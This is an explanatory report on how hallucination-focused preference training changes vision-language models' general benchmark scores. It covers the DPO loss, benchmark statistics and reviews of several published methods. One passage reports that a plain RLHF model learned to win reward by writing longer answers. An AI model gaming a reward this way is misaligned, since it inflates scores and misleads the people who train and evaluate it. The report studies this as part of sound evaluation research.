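# How hallucination-focused preference training changes the general benchmark scores of vision-language models

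## How the training works and what the general benchmarks test

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. Such models hallucinate, meaning they make statements the image does not support. Since 2023, researchers have tried to reduce hallucination with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same image, one marked as better and the other as worse. Scores on general tests of visual understanding sometimes fall after this training. This report examines how large the losses are and which training choices cause them.

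*A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) divides the typical model into three parts: an image encoder, which turns the picture into numerical features, a pre-trained language model, and a connector between them. In LLaVA, an open model on which much later work builds, the connector is just a single trainable matrix that converts the encoder's output into vectors of the same size as the language model's word vectors (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Visual Instruction Tuning*). The language model then processes the image like text next to the question, and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most of the parameters are in the language model. In Qwen-VL, for example, the language model has about 7.7 billion, the encoder 1.9 billion and the connector 0.08 billion.

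Preference training usually comes last, after pre-training on captioned images and after instruction tuning, which teaches the model to follow requests. By that point a single set of weights handles many tasks. As *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains, the wording of the prompt determines whether the model writes a caption, reads a sign or counts people, and how long its answer is.

### Preference pairs

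Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe a typical hallucination in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. LLaVA is given an image of a parked motorcycle with nobody on it and asked about the rider's gender, and it answers that the rider is a woman. In longer answers, the invented details tend to be smaller and appear among correct ones.

Suppose a photograph shows a wooden table with a blue mug and a plate of toast, and a grey cat asleep on a chair. The prompt is "Describe this image." A preference pair for it could look like this:

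- Chosen: "A blue mug and a plate of toast stand on a wooden table. A grey cat is asleep on a chair."
- Rejected: "A blue mug and a plate of toast stand on a wooden table, next to a jar of jam. A grey cat on a chair is watching the food."

The jam is an invented object, and the cat is in the picture but not awake. Everything else in the rejected answer is true.

Such pairs can come from people. Sun and colleagues sampled answers from their own model, which makes them on-policy data, and had crowdworkers compare them. The workers were told to pick the answer with less hallucination, and to consider helpfulness only when both answers were free of it. Ten thousand comparisons cost about $3,000. Machines can produce pairs more cheaply. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) trained on an existing set of 180,000 pairs. Some of the rejected answers came from a model prompted with a weakened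 image, and the others from a language model that inserted errors. Those with inserted errors, called corrupted rejected answers, resemble the one about the jam.

### The DPO loss

Recent work on hallucination has turned to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed for text-only language models. The loss compares two models' probabilities for the same answer y, through the difference

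$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

Here x is the prompt, which for a vision-language model includes the image, y_w is the chosen answer, and y_l is the rejected one. 𝒟 is the set of preference pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over that set. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, assigns to the whole answer y. π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. β is a positive constant that the developer sets before training.

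Δ(y) measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. At the start the two models are identical, so Δ is zero for both answers and the loss for every pair is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss depends only on the gap between Δ(y_w) and Δ(y_l), and it falls as the gap widens. It can therefore fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely, if the rejected answer loses probability faster. When both answers begin with the same words, those words don't affect the gap. In the pair above, the answers first differ after "table", where the chosen answer has a full stop and the rejected one has a comma, so the pair partly teaches the model to end the sentence sooner.

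Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient gives more weight to a pair when the model still ranks the worse answer above the better one. They found that without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

In reinforcement learning from a reward model, developers instead train a second model to score answers, then adjust the main model to write answers that score highly, minus a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the reference model, which measures how far its output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. DPO follows from the same objective. For any reward r(x, y), the ideal solution is the reference model's probability for an answer multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward, which gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They substituted this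 into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons in which the chance of preferring one answer is σ of the difference in rewards. The prompt term cancels in the subtraction, leaving the DPO loss, which developers can use without training a separate reward model or generating answers during training.

The reference model is the training's starting point, and β sets how strongly the training resists moving away from it. A pair has little further effect once σ reaches about 0.9, which requires β times the gap to be about 2.2. The gap must therefore grow to 22 with β at 0.1 but only to 11 with β at 0.2, so a higher β means less movement. Qiu and colleagues, who set β to 0.2, describe a trade-off in which a larger value preserves generalization, while a smaller one fits the preferences more closely but risks overfitting.

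This protection is incomplete, however. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint is only implicit in the loss, through the reference model, and that the loss uses only the reference model's probabilities for the two answers in each pair. If the pairs contain no multiple-choice questions, no term in the loss directly prevents the model's answers to such questions from changing.

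### The general benchmarks

A general benchmark tests broad visual understanding and was not designed to measure hallucination. The table lists the ones that recur in this literature. For scale, its last column gives the scores that *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, a common starting point for hallucination training. The paper has no MMStar score because that benchmark came out later.

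| Benchmark | Questions | Expected answer | Scale | LLaVA-1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | about 2,370 | yes or no | 0 to 2,000 (perception), 0 to 800 (cognition) | 1,510.7 (perception) |
| MMBench | 3,217 in the 2024 revision | one of up to four options | 0 to 100% | 64.3 |
| MMStar | 1,500 | one option | 0 to 100% | none |
| SEED-Bench | 19,242 | one of four options | 0 to 100% | 58.6 |
| GQA | 1.7 million in the balanced set | a word or short phrase | 0 to 100% | 62.0 |
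| MM-Vet | 218 | open, from one word to an essay | 0 to 100 | 31.1 |
| LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) | 60 | open, often a paragraph | percentage of a reference answer's score | 65.4 |

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has two questions for every image, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. Each question ends with the instruction "Please answer yes or no." Of the 14 subtasks, ten cover perception, such as recognizing landmarks or identifying the existence, number, position and color of objects. The other four cover cognition, which are commonsense reasoning, arithmetic, translation and reading code. The score for a subtask is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions correct, so each subtask is worth up to 200 points. Random guessing yields about 75 points per subtask, or 750 for perception. Some papers report only the perception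 score and others report the sum of both parts, so their totals are not comparable.

*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) makes guessing much harder by putting each multiple-choice question to the model several times, with the options rotated each time. The model gets credit only if it answers correctly every time. In the paper's example, a model picks the right number of apples in an image in three of four rotations and gets no credit. A model that guessed at random would pass a four-option question about once in 256 tries. When a model replies with a phrase instead of a letter, as many do, GPT-4 matches the phrase to an option.

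*SEED-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoids the matching step. It computes the probability that the model assigns to each of the four options and takes the most probable one as the model's answer, so the model does not have to write anything. Nine of the twelve question categories concern still images and three concern video.

MMStar addresses a weakness in older tests. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) showed that language models could answer many benchmark questions without the image. GeminiPro, for example, scored 42.9% on the college-level test MMMU from the text alone. The MMStar team took questions from existing benchmarks, discarded those that more than two of eight language models could answer without the image, and had people check the rest. *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024) reports that 424 of MMStar's 1,500 questions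 came from SEED-Bench and 366 from MMBench, so results on these three tests are not fully independent.

GQA consists of questions about photographs that take several steps to answer, such as "Is the bowl to the right of the green apple?" Hudson and Manning (2019) generated the questions automatically from annotated maps of the objects in each scene and measured human accuracy at 89.3%. Scoring usually requires an exact match with the reference answer. Liu, Duan and colleagues point out that under such a rule "bicycle" is wrong when the reference answer is "bike".

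The two remaining benchmarks accept free-text answers, which a language model grades. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) wrote questions for MM-Vet that combine abilities such as recognition, text reading, spatial awareness and arithmetic. GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference and gives it a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the benchmark score is the average times 100. LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) has 24 images, including memes, paintings and sketches, with questions that call for conversation, detailed description or reasoning. According to *An Empirical Study of Scaling Instruct-Tuned Large Multimodal Models* (2023), GPT-4 scores both the model's answer and a reference answer, and the result is the ratio of the model's score to the reference's. This ratio can exceed 100%. The same study warns that differences on such a small test might not be statistically significant.

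Most of these tests date from 2023 or 2024, but researchers still use them. In November 2026, *Learning from Another Angle* (2026) reported results on MM-Vet, MME, MMStar and MMBench, and *Beyond Logits* (2026) used LLaVA-Bench.

### Hallucination tests and the alignment tax

Hallucination tests check more narrowly whether the model's statements match the picture. POPE consists of yes/no questions about whether an object is present. Object HalBench has the model describe photographs and counts the objects it mentions that are not in them. AMBER combines free descriptions with yes/no questions. MMHal-Bench has 96 open-ended questions, and GPT-4 grades the responses for hallucination using a human-written answer. Sun and colleagues, who introduced MMHal-Bench, caution that short or evasive answers can score well on it. The hallucination tests overlap somewhat with the general ones, since MME's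 existence subtask is much like POPE.

An alignment tax is a loss of general ability that comes with preference training. In vision-language models, it shows up as lower general benchmark scores than the same model had before that training. Comparing against other models can miss this loss, because a trained model can outscore them and still do worse than it did before. Sun and colleagues used the term for their own results in 2023. After reinforcement learning, their 7-billion-parameter model fell from 52.1% to 51.4% on MMBench, though the 13-billion-parameter version rose from 57.5% to 60.1%. Qiu and colleagues write that plain DPO often leads to "noticeable degradation" in general abilities.

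It is not obvious why hallucination-focused preference training should change general benchmark scores. Most of the training pairs are long descriptions, while most general benchmarks require a one-word or one-letter answer. Training a model to leave out objects that aren't in the image gives it no practice in answering multiple-choice questions.

Models learn an answer format in training, and some benchmark scores depend heavily on it. Liu and colleagues found that the original LLaVA did poorly on tests with short answers and tended to say yes to yes/no questions. Adding a set of short-answer questions to its training data raised its MME perception score from 809.6 to 1,197.0. Attaching the sentence "Answer the question using a single word or phrase" to those questions raised the score again to 1,323.8, with no new images or facts. On MM-Vet, where answers can be long, the same sentence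 coincided with a drop from 27.7 to 26.3. Models can also answer too briefly. InstructBLIP, which was trained on many short answers, replied "yes" when a user asked whether an image was unusual and requested a detailed explanation.

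## How large a score change has to be before it means anything

A benchmark score may fall after preference training because of the training itself, the particular questions in the test, the way the researchers ran the test, or chance in a single training run. The last three effects are small on some benchmarks and very large on others.

### What one answer is worth on MME

MME scores each subtask by adding the percentage of correct answers to the percentage of images with both answers correct. Each image therefore contributes 200 points to the subtask's average if both answers are right, 50 if one is right and 0 if neither is. When a model gets one more answer wrong, the subtask score falls by 150 divided by the number of images if the other answer for that image is right, or by 50 divided by the number of images if it is wrong.

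The subtasks differ tenfold in size, according to the counts that Fu and colleagues give:

| Subtask | Images in each | Questions in each | Most that one answer can change the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, translation, code, text reading | 20 | 40 | 7.5 |
| Existence, count, position, color | 30 | 60 | 5.0 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 70 | 140 | 2.1 |
| Movie posters | 147 | 294 | 1.0 |
| Celebrities | 170 | 340 | 0.9 |
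| Scenes, landmarks, artworks | 200 | 400 | 0.75 |

Every subtask has the same weight in the total, so each question in a small subtask counts for far more. The small arithmetic, translation and code subtasks make up three quarters of the cognition score, and six changed answers in them are enough to move it by 40 points. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported that LLaVA-1.5-7B's cognition score fell from 355.7 to 313.9 after preference training, a drop that seven lost answers out of 260 could produce.

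The standard error describes how much a score would typically vary if the test contained different questions of the same kind. Fu and colleagues print both percentages for every subtask, so one can work out how many images earned 200, 50 or 0 points. The model they list as LLaVA scored 1,531 on perception, with a standard error of about 31 points, and 295 on cognition, with a standard error of about 21 points. Most of the uncertainty in perception comes from text reading and the four 30-image subtasks, because these five subtasks supply half of the points but contain only 140 of the 1,057 images.

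MME scores also depend on how a model phrases its answers. Fu and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it did not begin with yes or no, even if it was otherwise correct. GPT-4V refused to identify people and scored 0 out of 200 on celebrities. LLaVA scored 153 on that subtask, which more than accounts for its 122-point lead over GPT-4V's perception total of 1,409. A model that always answers yes gets 50 points per subtask, fewer than the 75 expected from random guessing. Training that stops a model from always answering yes can therefore raise its MME score even if the model recognizes what is in the images no better than before.

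### Sampling error on the other benchmarks

When each question is simply right or wrong, the standard error depends only on the share of correct answers p and the number of questions n:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

MMStar has 1,500 questions, and LLaVA-1.5-7B answers about 33% correctly, so the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points. MMBench has 2,974 questions, so at a score near 50% the standard error is about 0.9 points. Rotating the answer options doesn't change this calculation, because a model still either passes or fails each question.

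The count of 2,974 questions comes from *MM-LIMA* (2023), while newer papers such as *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (2026) use the revised set of 3,217. The standard error is nearly the same for both, but the scores come from different sets of questions. The tool that matches free-text answers to options can also differ. *MM-LIMA* describes using ChatGPT, not GPT-4.

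If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 1.4 times that of one score, or 1.7 points on MMStar. By convention, a difference is statistically significant when it exceeds about two standard errors, which would be 3.4 points on MMStar. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 20.

LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 33%, only about eight points above the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. A two-point fall would remove a quarter of that advantage, yet it could still be due to chance.

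### Comparing the same questions before and after

The two models do not answer separate questions, however. They take the same test, and a model usually gives the same answer before and after a short round of training. The difference between the scores comes entirely from the questions on which one model is right and the other wrong. If the training loses b questions and gains c, the score changes by (c − b)/n, and the standard error of that change is approximately

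$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

Suppose that after preference training, a model gets 90 MMStar questions wrong that it previously got right, and 60 right that it previously got wrong. Its score falls by 30 questions out of 1,500, or 2.0 points. The paired standard error is √150/1,500, or 0.8 points, so the fall is about two and a half standard errors and probably real. Someone who knew only the two total scores would have to use the unpaired standard error of 1.7 points and would conclude that the fall could easily be chance.

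A paired comparison requires both models' answers to every question, but papers normally print only the totals. Researchers also copy some scores from earlier papers, and may then have no individual answers to compare. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) includes copied scores for several of the models in its main table.

The significance of the 42-point fall on MME cognition could depend on how many answers improved and how many got worse, which the totals don't show. If exactly seven answers changed and all seven got worse, the probability of a result that one-sided, in either direction, would be 1 in 64 by chance. If dozens of answers changed, some for better and some for worse, the same fall would be unremarkable.

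### One model with several baselines

When papers report different scores for the same model on the same questions, before any preference training, the gap must come from the evaluation: the prompt, the software, the way of extracting answers, or the judge. Sampling error cannot explain it, because neither the weights nor the questions differ.

Zhao and colleagues report an MME cognition score of 355.7 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, while Qiu and colleagues report 307.5. Both papers report the same perception score, 1,510.7, which suggests that they tested the same model in much the same way. Yet the 48-point gap between their cognition scores is larger than the loss Zhao and colleagues reported after training. Their trained model would show a 6-point gain if it were compared with Qiu and colleagues' baseline.

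MMStar has a single correct option per question, which leaves less room for interpretation, but its published baselines also differ. *PEA-DPO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 30.3 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, while another published score is 33.3, a difference of 45 questions. After training, the model in *PEA-DPO* scored 32.8, which is 2.5 points above the paper's own baseline but 0.5 points below the other.

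The gap is largest on LLaVA-Bench, where LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 63.8 in Qiu and colleagues' paper and 82.3 in Feng and colleagues'.

A single paper can report different baseline scores for the same model. Amirloo and colleagues give LLaVA-1.6-7B's LLaVA-Bench score as 80.85 in most of their tables but 78.96 in one. In that table, the model they trained with DPO on POVID, a set of preference pairs whose rejected answers were corrupted, scores 78.63. The loss is either 2.2 points or 0.3, depending on the baseline. Zhao and colleagues similarly report MiniGPT-4's gain on MME cognition as 64 points in their text but 36 in their table.

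A baseline is only useful, then, if the same researchers ran it with the same settings as the trained model.

### Judges and answer length on LLaVA-Bench

LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions, so its sampling error is large. If the scores of individual answers typically vary by 20 points around the average, the standard error is 20/√60, or about 2.6 points. Scores also vary with the judge. Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4 and the official scripts, while Feng and colleagues used the later GPT-4o. The score is the ratio of the judge's rating of the model's answer to its rating of the reference answer, so a judge that is stricter with the reference or more lenient with the model will raise it. The difference in judges probably explains much of the gap between 63.8 and 82.3, although neither group ran both judges on the same answers.

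Amirloo and colleagues changed the judge on a related test, MMHal-Bench, but kept its questions and grading prompts. The standard judge, GPT-4, cannot see the image and relies on a reference answer and a list of objects. They found that it sometimes marked correct details as hallucinations because the reference did not mention them, so they replaced it with GPT-4o and gave it the image.

The new judge reversed one of the paper's comparisons. With the old judge, the untrained LLaVA-1.6-7B scored 2.95 and a version trained on a mixture of fixed and newly sampled pairs scored 2.83. With the new judge, they scored 2.75 and 3.10. LLaVA-Bench could have the same problem if the judge cannot see images. According to *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (2024), the benchmark pairs each image with a detailed written description, which such a judge has to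 rely on.

Answer length can affect LLaVA-Bench scores because the benchmark rewards completeness as well as accuracy. Amirloo and colleagues point out that a model can learn to reduce its hallucinations just by writing shorter, less useful answers. Its LLaVA-Bench score could then fall even if it still recognized as much in the images as before.

Results from Qiu and colleagues, who also measured coverage, fit this account. Coverage is the share of the objects in an image that a model's description mentions, so it roughly indicates how full the model's answers are. After DPO, coverage for LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 51.0% to 58.4%, and its LLaVA-Bench score rose from 63.8 to 70.5. For the newer LLaVA-OneVision 7B, coverage fell from 74.8% to 66.5% and the LLaVA-Bench score fell from 80.0 to 72.9. But in Feng and colleagues' experiment, coverage fell from 51.0% to 46.7% while the LLaVA-Bench score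 rose from 82.3 to 86.5. A change on LLaVA-Bench is hard to interpret without knowing the average length of the answers.

### Variation between training runs

Even a perfect test would compare only two particular models, and retraining either one with the same data and settings but a different random order of examples would produce a somewhat different model. Qiu and colleagues repeated their training with three random seeds and found little variation in the reward curves, which track how training changes the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. They do not report how much the benchmark scores varied.

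Their results for different values of β suggest that it could be considerable. Since a higher β means less movement from the reference model, any damage to general ability should shrink steadily as β rises. With plain DPO the scores were instead:

| β | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45.3 | 57.7 |
| 0.2 | 58.5 | 47.9 |
| 0.3 | 56.8 | 54.7 |
| 0.4 | 58.9 | 55.4 |

The model with the worst GQA score has the best SEED-Bench score. Qiu and colleagues used about 14,000 SEED-Bench questions, for which the standard error is only 0.4 points, so the four models do perform differently on the test. It is much less clear that β is the reason, because a minor change to Qiu and colleagues' own method also shifted the score. The method uses two other models to estimate how difficult each pair is, and when they replaced one of these with a larger model, the SEED-Bench score fell from 64.8 to 56.2.

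Scores may differ between runs because small differences in training change how a model formats short answers, which could affect thousands of questions at once. Whatever the cause, a difference of several points between single runs is weak evidence about any one training choice, even on a very large test.

### Rules of thumb

The table shows roughly how large a score difference between two models has to be to mean anything when the same researchers tested both in the same way. The third column assumes that only the total scores are available. The last column assumes a paired comparison in which one item in ten changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For MME, it assumes that one image in ten went from two correct answers to one, or from one to two.

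| Benchmark | Standard error of one score | Threshold from totals alone | Threshold from paired answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME perception | 31 | 90 | 45 |
| MME cognition | 21 | 60 | 40 |
| MMBench | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| MMStar | 1.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| SEED-Bench (images) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| GQA (10,000 questions) | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| MM-Vet | up to 3.1 | 9 | 4 |
| LLaVA-Bench | about 2.6 | 7 | depends on the judge |

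The thresholds account only for chance in which questions the test includes. For SEED-Bench and GQA, variation between training runs is probably a larger problem, and a change of less than about five points needs support from repeated runs or other models. On MME, a loss spread over the large subtasks is more convincing than the same loss in arithmetic, translation or code. A one-point change on MMBench or MMStar means little by itself. On LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet, the two scores being compared should come from the same judge.

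Papers that report many benchmarks will have some significant changes by chance. With eight independent tests and no real effect, the probability that at least one change exceeds two standard errors is about a third. A fall that recurs on several benchmarks, or in several models trained the same way, is better evidence of an alignment tax than one large fall, even if none of the individual changes exceeds two standard errors.

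## What the authors of each method reported

When researchers propose a way to reduce hallucination, they often run a general benchmark or two to check that the model has not become worse at other tasks. They usually test the model themselves before and after training, which is the comparison needed to measure an alignment tax. They also choose which benchmarks to include and how to describe the results. The papers on six methods, published from 2023 to 2026, report mostly small gains and losses. Four of them report at least one drop in score, and only one group of authors called this an alignment tax.

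### LLaVA-RLHF

Before starting reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues trained the original LLaVA further on 83,000 yes/no questions, 16,000 multiple-choice questions and 23,000 captions. This supervised step raised the 7B model's MMBench score from 38.7% to 52.1%, and the reinforcement learning then lowered it to 51.4%. Comparing the finished model, LLaVA-RLHF, only with the original LLaVA would show a 12.7-point gain and hide the drop caused by reinforcement learning.

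The 7B model's loss of 0.7 points could easily be chance. Its logical reasoning score fell from 28.3% to 24.2%, but its score for fine-grained perception across several objects rose from 35.9% to 40.0%. The 13B model improved on all six question types. Sun and colleagues described the 7B result as a subtle degradation, compared it to the alignment tax seen in text-only models, and predicted that larger models would not show it. Two model sizes are weak evidence for that prediction, especially as the 13B model also received images at a higher resolution (336 by 336 pixels, against 256 by 256).

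Their tests of simpler versions of the method are more informative. All four rows below concern the 7B model:

| Training | MMBench | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 52.1 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Plain version, 7B reward model | 50.8 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Plain version, 13B reward model | 48.9 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Full method, 13B reward model | 51.4 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

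With the 13B reward model, the plain version lost 3.2 points on MMBench, more than sampling error would readily explain. Its MMHal-Bench score did not improve. It gained 7.1 points on LLaVA-Bench, so a paper that reported only that benchmark would have made the training look clearly successful. According to Sun and colleagues, the model had learned to earn high rewards by writing longer answers.

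The full method recovered most of the MMBench loss, scoring 51.4%. It gives the reward model human-written captions of the image and penalizes long answers. It also penalizes wrong answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions, and Sun and colleagues included 22,000 such questions in the reinforcement learning. Because this gave the model practice in the format that MMBench uses, the score is probably higher than feedback on hallucination alone would have produced. The full method changes several things at once, so their effects cannot be separated from these results.

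Sun and colleagues also give an MMBench score of 52.4% in their introduction and 51.4% in their tables. The 52.4% is probably a typing error, but it would turn the 0.7-point loss into a 0.3-point gain.

### HA-DPO

Zhao and colleagues applied their method, HA-DPO, to three models. They had a model describe 2,000 images, and GPT-4 corrected the errors using human annotations of the same images. GPT-4 then rewrote the correct and incorrect versions in a common style and turned some of them into questions with a right and a wrong answer. This produced about 16,000 preference pairs. The MME scores were:

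| Model | Perception before | Perception after | Cognition before | Cognition after | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 733.8 | 1,092.2 | 198.2 | 234.3 | +394.5 |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 1,344.9 | 1,416.2 | 232.5 | 233.2 | +72.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 1,510.7 | 1,502.6 | 355.7 | 313.9 | −49.9 |

In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues highlight MiniGPT-4, whose total score rose by 42%, from 932 to 1,326. In the main text they discuss the gains of MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP and conclude that removing hallucinations clearly improves general ability. They do not mention the drop in LLaVA-1.5's score, which appears in the same table.

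MiniGPT-4's gain may be weak evidence of better image understanding. Before training, it answered yes to about 98% of the questions on POPE, half of which have yes as the correct answer. After training, it answered yes to 42% to 53%, depending on the question set. On MME, MiniGPT-4 started with a cognition score of 198.2, close to the 200 a model gets by always answering yes. Its perception score of 733.8 was slightly below the 750 expected from random guessing.

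The model's descriptions are a useful check, because a bias toward answering yes cannot affect them in the same way. On the easiest POPE questions, MiniGPT-4's accuracy rose from 51.1% to 86.1%, but the share of sentences in its descriptions with a hallucination fell only from 47.3% to 44.4%. If the model had become much better at recognizing objects, its descriptions should have improved more. Correcting this bias therefore probably accounts for a good part of the MME gain, though Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the model answered yes on MME.

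The models with the lowest starting scores gained the most. LLaVA-1.5 started with the highest score and had little bias to correct, since it answered yes to between 51% and 61% of POPE questions. But Zhao and colleagues also trained the models differently. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 50 times higher for MiniGPT-4 than for LLaVA-1.5. They also added a term to MiniGPT-4's loss that continued its training on earlier instruction data. The term was meant partly to prevent a drop in performance, but they switched it off for the other two models and did not test whether it would have prevented a drop in LLaVA-1.5.

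LLaVA-1.5's 8-point fall in perception is negligible. Its 42-point fall in cognition is about as large as chance could produce, so it is at most weak evidence of an alignment tax.

### RLHF-V

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) preferred tests with long answers because they found yes/no questions a poor guide to how models behave in open-ended conversation. They started from Muffin, a model built on a 13B language model, and had people correct the hallucinated parts of answers from Muffin and other models. They then trained Muffin on only 1,400 of these corrections, using a version of DPO that gives the corrected words five times the weight of the rest. They set β to 0.5, which holds the model closer to its starting point than the 0.1 used in HA-DPO. The share of image descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%.

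On LLaVA-Bench, one of the three category scores rose and two fell:

| Category | Muffin | RLHF-V | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 89.3 | 93.1 | +3.8 |
| Detailed description | 79.7 | 75.3 | −4.4 |
| Complex reasoning | 97.7 | 91.6 | −6.1 |

The average score fell from 88.9 to 86.7. Yu and colleagues considered the results comparable to the base model's and concluded that training had made the model more trustworthy without making it less helpful.

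The word "comparable" is statistically defensible. Their version of LLaVA-Bench has 30 questions per category, 90 in total, whereas the In-the-Wild version has 60. If the scores of individual answers vary by about 20 points, a difference between two category scores means little unless it is at least roughly 10 points. Scores also vary between papers. For detailed description, Sun and colleagues reported 82.5 for their 13B LLaVA-RLHF model, while Yu and colleagues reported 74.3 for the same model. But with this much noise, a real loss of several points could also have gone undetected, so the results cannot establish that helpfulness was unharmed.

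The two falls might not come from preference training, because Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs with very short answers. Such training can lower LLaVA-Bench scores by itself. When Sun and colleagues added only VQAv2 questions to LLaVA's training data, its LLaVA-Bench score dropped from 81.0 to 30.4, although it rose to 86.3 when they added multiple-choice questions and captions as well. Yu and colleagues trained a version on VQAv2 without the preference data but did not report its LLaVA-Bench score.

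Yu and colleagues reported that the versions with and without preference training both scored 80.0% on VQAv2. The test has about 107,000 questions, so the standard error is only about 0.1 points, and the matching scores are good evidence that preference training can leave short-answer accuracy intact. The result may not carry over to other tests, because both versions had trained on questions of exactly this kind. Yu and colleagues give no VQAv2 score for Muffin itself. They explain that most models must be fine-tuned to give short answers before they can do reasonably well on the test.

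The paper also mentions OmniLMM-12B, a stronger model the team built with the same method. It scored 1,637 on MME perception and 71.1 on the image questions of SEED-Bench. These scores are high for its size, but without scores from before the preference training, we can't tell whether the training raised or lowered them.

### RLAIF-V and PEA-DPO

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, replaced the human annotators with open models. The model in training wrote several answers to each prompt, so the data were on-policy. A language model split each answer into separate claims, such as "The clock reads around 11:20," and a second vision-language model judged whether each claim was true. In each pair, the chosen answer was the one with fewer rejected claims. The researchers filtered the pairs so that chosen and rejected answers differed in length by less than a word on average. They trained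 in four rounds, collecting new answers to 4,000 prompts in each. The prompts included short questions and text-reading tasks as well as requests for descriptions.

MMStar is the only standard general benchmark in the paper. LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 33.3% to 35.4% with a 34B model judging its claims, and OmniLMM 12B, which judged its own claims, rose from 39.7% to 40.9%. Both gains are too small to be convincing from the totals alone, although the 2.1-point gain could be significant in a comparison of individual answers. Yu and colleagues concluded that their method reduces hallucination without sacrificing performance on other tasks. That is a broad claim to base on one benchmark, especially since they report only the overall score for MMStar, which covers six kinds of ability.

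The RLAIF-V paper also introduces RefoMB, a test in which GPT-4 compares the model's free-form answers with those of GPT-4V. On its 99 development questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's win rate rose from 16.2% to 22.5% after training, and OmniLMM's rose from 18.5% to 28.3%. The test instructs GPT-4 to count hallucinations when it picks the winner, so these gains may partly reflect the same improvement that the hallucination tests measure.

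Feng and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 22,000 preference pairs released by the RLAIF-V team. Their method, PEA-DPO, adds a comparison between images, training the model to give the chosen answer a higher probability with the original image than with a copy that has an important part masked. The version they tested has no reference model. Its loss uses the average log-probability per token and stops increasing the gap within a pair once it reaches a set target. This target limits the training, but the loss includes no measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point.

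Feng and colleagues reported general scores on four benchmarks, one of them in two parts:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 30.3 | 32.8 | +2.5 |
| AI2D (school science diagrams) | 49.1 | 51.9 | +2.8 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 82.3 | 86.5 | +4.2 |
| MMMU, validation set | 32.1 | 30.8 | −1.3 |
| MMMU, test set | 35.3 | 33.4 | −1.9 |

They described the MMMU scores as comparable and concluded that the method preserves general ability or even improves it slightly. "Comparable" is fair for the validation set, which has 900 questions. But on the test set, which has about 10,500, the score fell by 1.9 points, or about 200 correct answers. That is almost three standard errors, even without comparing individual answers. This fall and the 3.2-point MMBench loss in Sun and colleagues' plain version are the hardest of the multiple-choice losses in these papers to attribute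 to the choice of questions, though each comes from a single training run.

The MMStar result agrees with the one in RLAIF-V, which strengthens the evidence for both. Both groups trained the same model on data from the same source and found a gain of two to two and a half points, although their baselines differ by three points.

The same training raised the score on one multiple-choice benchmark, MMStar, and lowered it on another, the college-level MMMU. Unlike MMStar, MMMU contains many questions that a language model can answer without the image. Training that makes a model rely more on the image could therefore help on MMStar but not on MMMU, and could even lower the MMMU score if the model loses some of its knowledge of academic subjects. Feng and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also trained a 13B model but reported general scores only for the 7B one.

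### Models without general scores

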